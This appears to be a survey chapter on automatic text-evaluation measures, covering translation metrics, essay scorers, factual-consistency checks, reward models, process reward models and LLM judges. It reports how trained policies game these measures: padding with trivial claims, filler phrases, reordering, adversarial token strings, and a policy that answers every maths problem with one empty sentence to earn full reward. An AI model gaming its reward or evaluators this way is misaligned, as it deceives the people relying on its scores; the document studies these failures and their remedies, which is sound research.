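A reference-free measure has to judge whether two texts in different languages mean the same thing. A system could exploit this by returning the source untranslated, since a copy has exactly the same meaning. He et al. tested this by submitting each source sentence as its own translation, and the reference-free version of COMET did not score the copies below the human translations. A multilingual encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. This helps the measure compare a source with a translation, but it also makes a copy look like a perfect match.

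Developers can't penalise all copied text, since names and some quotations should stay as they are. This is one reason MetricX-25 receives the names of the languages. For languages with several major varieties, the input also includes the country, such as Egypt for Arabic.

Besides the Serbian translations in Latin script, WMT25 had similar errors in two other languages. Some systems wrote standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The table gives the F1 scores of four measures for detecting catastrophic translations in all three languages. One of the measures, a sentinel, takes only the source as input, so it can't distinguish good translations of a sentence from bad ones.

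| Language | Source-only sentinel | COMET | MetricX-25 | COMETKiwi | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 76% | 79% | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| Bhojpuri | 18% | 30% | 37% | 58% | 78% |
| Serbian | 8% | 42% | 49% | 55% | 86% |

The sentinel's 76% for Arabic may not be impressive, because flagging every translation would achieve the same score if 61% of them were catastrophic. MetricX-25 scored only one point higher, although its input can name the variety of Arabic. That label may not help much if few training examples pair it with a translation into the wrong variety. A separate language-identification program could catch many of these errors before any measure scores the text, although telling two varieties of Arabic apart is harder than telling Arabic from English.

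A regression head returns a number for any input, including empty text. A WMT25 test called MSLC25 included empty sources and empty translations, and Lavie and colleagues report that some measures gave them unexpected scores. A simple rule could give every empty translation of a non-empty source the lowest score. The team behind the test recommends that developers check such cases before releasing a measure.

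No simple rule catches a translation that starts correctly and then drifts into fluent, irrelevant text. According to the paper on CoDrift, the WMT25 test for this error, reference-free measures such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often give such translations high scores. MetricX is trained on synthetic examples that include unrelated translations, but a half-correct translation may resemble a good one more than an unrelated one.

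SEGALE-QE, another WMT25 entry, might help. It splits the source and the translation into sentences, matches them, and gives the worst possible score to any sentence without a counterpart. MetricX scores the rest, and the program averages the results. On ordinary translations with references available, SEGALE-QE's system-level agreement was 0.654, slightly below the 0.681 of the reference-free MetricX-25.

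### Essay scorers and BABEL

Automatic essay scorers are an older kind of supervised measure. Traditional ones count features such as essay length, word rarity and sentence complexity, and learn from human grades how much weight to give each. They don't compare essays with a reference answer, since students can answer a question in many ways. Longer essays with a wider vocabulary tend to get better grades when students are trying to make sense, but a writer can produce the same features in an essay that has no argument.

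Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used BABEL, a program he developed with a group of students in 2014, to show that automatic essay scorers can give high scores to nonsense. From up to three keywords, BABEL produces an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words. In one demonstration, a commercial scorer gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 points out of 6.

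To build BABEL, Perelman only had to guess which features the scorers rewarded. He didn't need access to a scorer's parameters or to train BABEL against its scores. The Educational Testing Service, whose e-rater program helps to grade several large examinations, later developed a filter that flags essays written by BABEL. Such a filter can recognise patterns typical of one generator, but it doesn't enable the scorer to detect whether an essay makes sense.

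## Measures of whether a text is supported by its source

Factual-consistency measures score whether a source supports a text, such as whether an article supports its summary, and they need no reference. Essay scorers can't do this because they have no source to check an essay's claims against. Factual-consistency measures don't test whether the text is true. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary with correct background information from elsewhere is accurate but inconsistent with its source.

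### Entailment scoring

SummaC uses entailment models, as Chen and Eger's translation measure does, but compares a summary with its article instead of a reference. These models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences and do badly on long documents. In one example, a model that received a whole article and a three-sentence summary gave a 91% probability that the article entailed the summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. SummaC therefore works on pairs of sentences:

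1. The program splits the article and the summary into sentences.
2. For each article sentence paired with each summary sentence, the model estimates the probability that the first entails the second.
3. Each summary sentence keeps its highest probability.
4. The score is the average of these values.

The three summary sentences in the example get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 0.985, as it should. But leaving the error in place and adding a fourth sentence with a value of 0.99, perhaps copied from the article, would also raise the score, to 0.75.

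A second version, SummaC-Conv, counts how many article sentences fall into each of 50 probability ranges instead of using only the highest probability. A small trained layer then turns the counts into a score for the summary sentence.

AlignScore is a similar measure that uses a model trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). It compares each summary sentence with chunks of the article about 350 tokens long, keeps the best match score and averages these scores over the summary. Larger chunks should help when the support for a summary sentence is spread over several sentences of the article.

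### Question answering

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a question about a consistent summary should get similar answers from the summary and the source. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested many ways of doing this and combined the best ones:

1. The program picks out the noun phrases in the summary and treats each as an answer.
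2. A model writes a question for each answer, using the summary as context.
3. A second model tries to answer each question from the summary, and the program discards questions that it can't answer.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source. A question without an answer there scores 0.
5. For the others, a third model scores how well the two answers match. The final score is the average over all questions.

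Suppose the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The answer to "Who did the Knicks beat?" is "the Rockets" in the source and "the Bucks" in the summary, and the two answers have a match score of only 0.20. An entailment measure also gives the summary a low score, 0.08, but the mismatched answers show where the error is.

QAFactEval's accuracy depends heavily on the details of its design. On validation data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 77.5%. This fell to 66.4% when the program asked only about named people, places and organisations, because a typical summary contains only about three of them. Without the two checks for unanswerable questions, it fell to 67.4%.

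On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, the best entailment measure 75.7%, and *QuestEval* (2021), an earlier question-answering measure, 68.2%. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv, fitted to labelled examples, reached 79.5%. Even the best of these measures made many errors on summaries not designed to fool it. Some of these were false negatives, as when an article said that a band would perform two shows, but the question-answering model found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?" and the correct summary lost credit.

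This design could also fail to detect a missing "not". If the source says that the drug does not reduce the risk of stroke and the summary says that it does, the answer to "What does the drug reduce the risk of?" might still be "stroke" for both.

### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore (2023) was designed for longer texts, and its standard test is biographies. A language model splits the text into short claims, and a second step checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is

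factual precision = supported claims / all claims

SAFE, a successor, checks claims against search results instead. Both make false claims easy to find, but *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes that the same text can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims, and that splitting can add claims the text never made or leave out ones it did.

Suppose a biography of a chemist contains four true claims and two false ones. Its factual precision is 4/6, or 67%. If the writer adds six trivial claims, such as "She was a person" and "She lived on Earth", the score rises to 10/12, or 83%, although both errors remain. With *k* such additions, the score is (4 + *k*)/(6 + *k*), so 34 of them would raise it to 95%.

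A text can also score well by saying less. A biography that makes only one claim scores 1/1 if the claim is true. On *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, a model that answers "No comment" to every question counts as perfectly truthful, so its designers also want answers to be informative. A length penalty can discourage very short texts but not padding, which rubric criteria that reward completeness can encourage.

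### Removing obvious and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can easily learn to pad its output. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious facts or to repeat the facts most likely to be true.

Their remedy, Core, is a filter between splitting and checking. It starts from a list of commonplaces that hold for anyone who might have a biography, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". Each claim *i* gets a weight

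*w*ᵢ = −log *P*(claim *i* | commonplaces)

where an entailment model estimates the probability. A claim with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Core then selects the claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim entails another. It also drops claims that follow from the commonplaces and limits the share of claims that the original text doesn't support. In the chemist's biography, this should remove the six additions and bring the score back to 4/6.

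The weights also discourage guessing. If a text says that a coin landed on both heads and tails, splitting the statement produces one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, because its weight is larger than the other two weights added together, and the score is 0.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
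| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Repetition didn't work well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added padding. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on the version with Core.

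The filter seems to change the scores of ordinary text only slightly in most cases. *DnDScore* (2024) applied it to claims from several splitting methods, and FActScore changed by at most two percent for all but one method, for which it fell by almost four percent. In Jiang and colleagues' test on medical questions, however, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Their padded texts were also written to raise the unfiltered score. A model trained to raise the filtered score might learn to pad with facts that are specific but easy to get right, such as a famous person's birthplace.

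### Phrases that add no information

Padding doesn't have to contain a claim about the subject. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for word pairs typical of the summaries that measures scored highest. They took the phrase "the document discusses" from these pairs, and also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document, much like one of He and colleagues' stress tests.

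These phrases alone scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and two other trained measures, UniEval and MiniCheck. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large and small language models.

In one example, chosen for its large effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date and 0.76 to the same claim followed by the assertion. Averaging separate scores for the two sentences can't fully explain the increase, because even a perfect 1 for the assertion would bring the average only to 0.67. The assertion must also have affected the score of the claim itself.

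Ramprasad and Wallace also compared real corrections with edits that should not affect the score. The corrections did not raise QuestEval's scores. Adding a random source sentence to a summary with an error greatly raised its score on most of the other measures, even though the error remained. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewording added a negation but kept the meaning.

The proposed remedy, which Ramprasad and Wallace did not test, is to give more weight to the main content of the source, so that filler adds little to the score. They did test GPT-4o-mini by prompting it to rate consistency, and the added phrases hardly affected its scores. But it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. It preferred an unsupported summary to a supported one in 0.2% of cases with ordinary Wikipedia articles. This rose to 3.1% with articles altered to contradict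 the facts, where the unsupported summary was true in reality. Language-model judges can also favour longer texts, so they may reward other kinds of padding.

### Word overlap, perplexity and length

These failures may occur because the measures have learned features that are usually present when a text is supported by its source. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto tested this explanation in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the usual test data but not in data chosen to separate the feature from the ratings.

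For summaries, the main suspected confound was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Copied sentences are usually faithful, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Durmus and colleagues used human ratings of 16 summarisers on news articles to test two entailment measures, FactCC, which is trained on artificially damaged sentences, and DAE, which checks grammatical relations between words. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC.

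This doesn't prove that the measures rely on copying, since a perfect measure would also correlate with density if copied summaries were more faithful. Durmus and colleagues therefore looked separately at summarisers that copied little (a density below 30) and still had a faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5. The table gives the share of pairs of systems that each measure put in the right order:

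| Measure | All 16 systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New measure, without the adversary | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| New measure, with the adversary | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within this group, both existing measures did worse than guessing. Systems of similar quality are harder to rank, but the last two rows suggest that the measures did badly partly because they relied on density.

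The new measure is the proposed correction. A shared encoder turns the article and summary into a vector. One part of the model uses the vector to predict whether the summary is faithful, while another, the adversary, uses it to predict density. The adversary learns to predict density as well as it can, but training changes the encoder to reduce

faithfulness loss − λ · density loss

so the encoder learns to make density hard to predict. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. This lowered the measure's correlation with density to 0.28. The test used a single set of news summarisers, and 59.2% is still not much better than guessing. Removing one known shortcut also doesn't prevent the model from learning another.

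For dialogue, Durmus and colleagues tested two measures that ignore the conversation, the length of a response and its perplexity under GPT-2. On one dataset, TopicalChat, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the three trained measures did. The best trained measure, USL-H, correlated at 0.32 with human ratings and 0.36 with length. On whether a Wikipedia passage supported a response, word overlap also agreed with people better than the trained measures did. They tested the adversarial correction only on summaries.

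### True statements in a misleading order

*RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, so a text can mislead even if all its statements are true.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) includes a test for texts that mislead by reordering claims the source supports. Suppose a source says that Mike hit Amy, that she left him, and that she then went out with John. A text that puts her going out with John first suggests that this provoked Mike to hit her. FActScore checks the same three claims whatever their order, so it should give this text the same score as one that keeps the source's order.

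The test, MontageLie, has 1,303 items based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events and wrote new versions with the events in a different order. Human checks of 50 items found that nearly all the new versions kept the events intact but changed the overall meaning. The results are the probability that a measure scores a correct summary above a reordered one, with 50% for guessing:

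| Measure | Average | Smallest changes in order |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| SummaC-Conv | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| AlignScore | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text at once | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% | 57.9% |

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

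order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

The program multiplies this by the share of events that the source supports, then averages the result with the share of supported descriptions, weighted by the number of events and descriptions. In the example, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so the misleading text scores 0.33 instead of 1.

DoveScore was only one point better than giving GPT-4o-mini the whole text, and slightly worse on the smallest changes. DoveScore uses the same model to find and sort the events, so sorting errors probably limit it. Newer models might do better with either method, since the strongest models tested were GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

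Checking the order of events wouldn't catch a text that orders them correctly but leaves out context or hints at an unsupported cause. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says that even a logically sound claim can mislead if readers infer more than the evidence supports. It also found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth, and mixed evidence on whether splitting helps. Arithmetic claims leave less to interpretation. VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted 6 to 92 of them.

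## Reward models trained on human preferences

Factual-consistency measures need a source to check a text against. Many chatbot requests, such as those for advice or a short story, come with neither a source nor a correct answer. To score the responses, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Like COMET, it is a supervised measure, but it learns from comparisons instead of ratings. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

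### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r* is the score, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and applying the sigmoid to it gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A.

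The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other, and this adjustment is about four and a half times as strong when the person chose B, because A had the higher score.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability as any other pair 1.5 apart, so you can't tell from a single score whether a response is good. If people compare two bad responses, training still raises the score of the one they prefer.

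### Reward models and translation measures

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and fail in similar ways, for example by rewarding features that merely correlate with quality. Yet the two research fields have little contact. Fewer than 10% of the citations he analysed went from one to the other.

COMET scores translations, while a reward model may have to score code, poems and refusals of harmful requests. What counts as a good refusal depends on the developer's policies, so a reward model built for one company may be wrong for another.

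Gehrmann tested what this breadth costs by running COMETKiwi, in a version from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark. The task was to pick which of two translations people had rated higher, using pairs with similar ratings. He compared it with the two best models on that benchmark, both of them general language models:

| Translation | COMETKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
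|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

COMETKiwi, a small specialised measure, was best for translation into Chinese and nearly best into German, but clearly worst into English. Such measures can therefore still be worth including in a comparison. But Gehrmann advises against using metrics and reward models interchangeably, because of Goodhart's law.

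### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on over-optimisation. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. These proxy models supplied the score to optimise, and the gold model showed whether the responses had really improved.

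They optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimised policy π:

KL = Σ π(*y*) · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where the sum covers all possible responses *y*. If a policy starts with two equally likely responses and ends up giving one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For best-of-*n* selection there is a direct formula:

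KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* = √KL, these curves fitted the average gold score:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. In both curves, the α term describes the initial improvement and the β term the later decline. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

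Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values. The best-of-*n* curve then gives:

| Responses (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, choosing from 60,000 responses gave a worse result than choosing from 10, even though the proxy score kept rising. They chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well.

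One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, the selected response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With *n* = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But with *n* = 30,000, the gold model gave a score of 0.55 to a response about potholes, higher than its score for the right answer. Single prompts are much noisier than the averages, but this example shows a limit of the design, since the gold model makes mistakes too.

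Gao and colleagues think the gold score declines mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the decline, because it would only slow the rise in the gold score.

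Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* selection to reach the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

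### Later tests of the curves

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy itself on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fit these methods with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

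Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxy models between 0.6 and 4 billion. Their question was how the number of comparisons, *M*, limits the improvement. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

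√min(log *M*, KL)

Once KL exceeds log *M*, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. More data raises this limit, but only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

The experiments covered that range of *M*. For the smallest proxy model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. Log *M* explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √log *M* when the labels were noisy, so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses from a fixed policy and did not train one. No people took part, so human preferences remain the main untested case.

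### Length

Length is the best-known shortcut. People often prefer longer responses because they contain more information, and a reward model can learn to reward the length itself. In Chang and colleagues' data, users chose the longer response 65.1% of the time. A reward model that considered only which response was longer would minimize its loss on such data by scoring the longer one log(0.651/0.349) = 0.62 higher. A policy could then increase its reward by padding its answers.

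*A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied length in RLHF, and later work cites it as evidence that reward models give longer outputs inflated scores regardless of quality. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested correcting the reward for length, an obvious remedy when policies exploit length. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. A policy that can no longer gain from length can presumably still exploit some other feature.

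### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished response, to identify where a long chain of reasoning went wrong.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of reward models for mathematics, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Skywork's models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the lowest step score is the score for the whole solution. Step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 would give 0.7 under Skywork's rule and 0.3 under Qwen's.

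Their first test changed existing solutions or the questions that went with them. The table gives the average change in score for the versions with 7 billion parameters:

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Made wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Replaced the question with an unrelated one | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Changed the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Added a false assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |

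The first two changes keep the meaning, so the scores should have barely moved, and they did barely move. The other three make the solution wrong or irrelevant, so the scores should have fallen sharply. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as reliable when the question is swapped, citing a common drop of about 0.8, but its average drop of 0.20 suggests that many swaps lowered the score little or not at all.

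Next, they used the models' parameters to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string, typically made up of words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly.

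Finally, they trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smallest Skywork model as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out how much of the gain was style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

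| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The remaining 57% can hardly reflect sound reasoning, since so few answers were correct. In the first test, rephrasing had barely affected ordinary solutions. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a measure can be insensitive to wording in ordinary text and still reward particular wording that emerges during training.

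Training against Qwen's model failed in another way. The policy began to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so it received a reward of 1.0, and accuracy fell to 0%. Qwen's model had resisted the token search, but that did not protect it against a policy that wrote almost nothing.

The policy in these experiments was small and the problems were very hard, so it had little chance of earning a reward by solving them. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a similar failure on grade-school mathematics. Using a process reward model to score whole solutions reduced one policy's accuracy from 71.11% to 31.16%. The same study found it safer to check final answers first and use the process reward model only when every sampled solution was wrong. The policy then could not gain reward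 by replacing a correct answer with a stylish wrong one.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Most benchmarks for reward models give each prompt a better response and one or more worse ones, and measure how often the better response gets the highest score. *HARVE* (2026) reports results on RewardHackBench, which pairs good responses with ones written to exploit reward models. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

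Some tricks produced much worse results than the averages. On "hedge stripping", presumably the removal of expressions of uncertainty, one model chose the good response only 21.4% of the time and another did so 40% of the time. A single such weakness is enough for a policy to exploit. Larger models were not always better, since the 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than models with 3 and 8 billion. Gehrmann cites a related finding that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's results predict the quality of the trained policy better than its average does.

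RewardBench 2, a newer version of a widely used benchmark, includes a "Ties" set in which several responses can be equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) used it to test four leading reward models and found them oversensitive, meaning they gave different scores to equally good responses. Counting how often the models chose good responses over bad ones would not reveal this.

Oversensitivity matters because training can magnify tiny differences in score. GRPO, the method Tiwari and colleagues used, subtracts the average score of a group of responses from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four equally good responses score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. These scores become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if they had been 3, 2, 2 and 1. Training then pushes the policy towards the first response and away from the last, even though they are equally good. The proposed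 remedy is to group similar scores and treat them as equal. This improved the balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones for all four models.

Reward models also produce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also mention a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training. Benchmark scores are therefore a weak guide for choosing a reward model for training.

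### Ensembles, adversarial training and fresh comparisons

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score an honest response 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and a padded one 2.4, 2.1 and 0.3. The padded response has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.4, but the honest one has the higher minimum, 1.3 against 0.3. Using the minimum makes a trick harder to exploit, because it has to work on every model. However, a good response then gets a low score if even one model wrongly gives it one.

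No way of combining scores helps if all the models share a weakness, which they might if they learned from the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, but according to the title of one study they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models with different weaknesses. They didn't test this, but it might work in their case, since a model that estimates the chance of success should give a low score to a solution that never starts.

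Adversarial training adds examples of known tricks to the training data and labels them as bad. Tiwari and colleagues recommend it for process reward models, again without testing it. The closest evidence comes from a language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Fine-tuning the judge on tokens that had fooled it prevented every collapse seen in earlier training runs, but a new search still found tokens that fooled it between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The method seems to protect against the tricks developers know about but not against others. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to rubrics by repeatedly writing bad responses that satisfy every criterion and then repairing the criteria.

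Another reply is to collect fresh comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns from the responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. Splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add

β · *d* · log *k*

to the gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the authors expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. The extra term offsets part of the decline that β causes but leaves the α term unchanged, so ordinary random error in the reward model would remain. Each round also needs new human judgements, the expense that reward models are meant to reduce.

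## Language models as judges and their systematic biases

A developer can give a language-model judge new criteria by editing its prompt, without the thousands of comparisons a reward model needs to learn what to score highly.

### What a judge receives and returns

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function

*R* = *P*θ(*X*, *C*)

where *X* is the text or texts to judge, *C* is the context, *R* is the result and θ stands for the model's parameters. The context includes the instructions and criteria, usually the question that the candidate answers, and sometimes a reference or a few graded examples. The result may be a score, a label, a choice or a ranking, often with an explanation. For example, a prompt might contain a question about inflation and two answers labelled A and B, and ask which is more accurate and helpful. The judge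 writes a short comparison and ends with "A", "B" or "tie", which a program then extracts.

Scoring each answer separately takes the least computation, since the judge reads each answer once. Comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per question. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that separate scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes. A judge can also rank three or more answers at once.

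### Win rates

Benchmarks usually turn pairwise choices into a win rate. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, has 805 instructions. The system under test, *m*, and a fixed baseline system, *b*, both respond to each one, and the judge gives the probability *f* that *m*'s response is better. Then

win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 · (average of *f* over all instructions)

If *m* has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of winning against *b* on three instructions, its win rate is the average, 60%, and *b*'s win rate against *m* is 40%. A system's win rate against itself is 50%.

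A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a win rate against one baseline doesn't determine the win rate against another. Some benchmarks therefore average over many opponents or fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons.

### Agreement with people

The method spread after Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first part of each question, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was about 70% for chatbots of similar quality and nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the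 average depends on how many easy pairs the benchmark contains.

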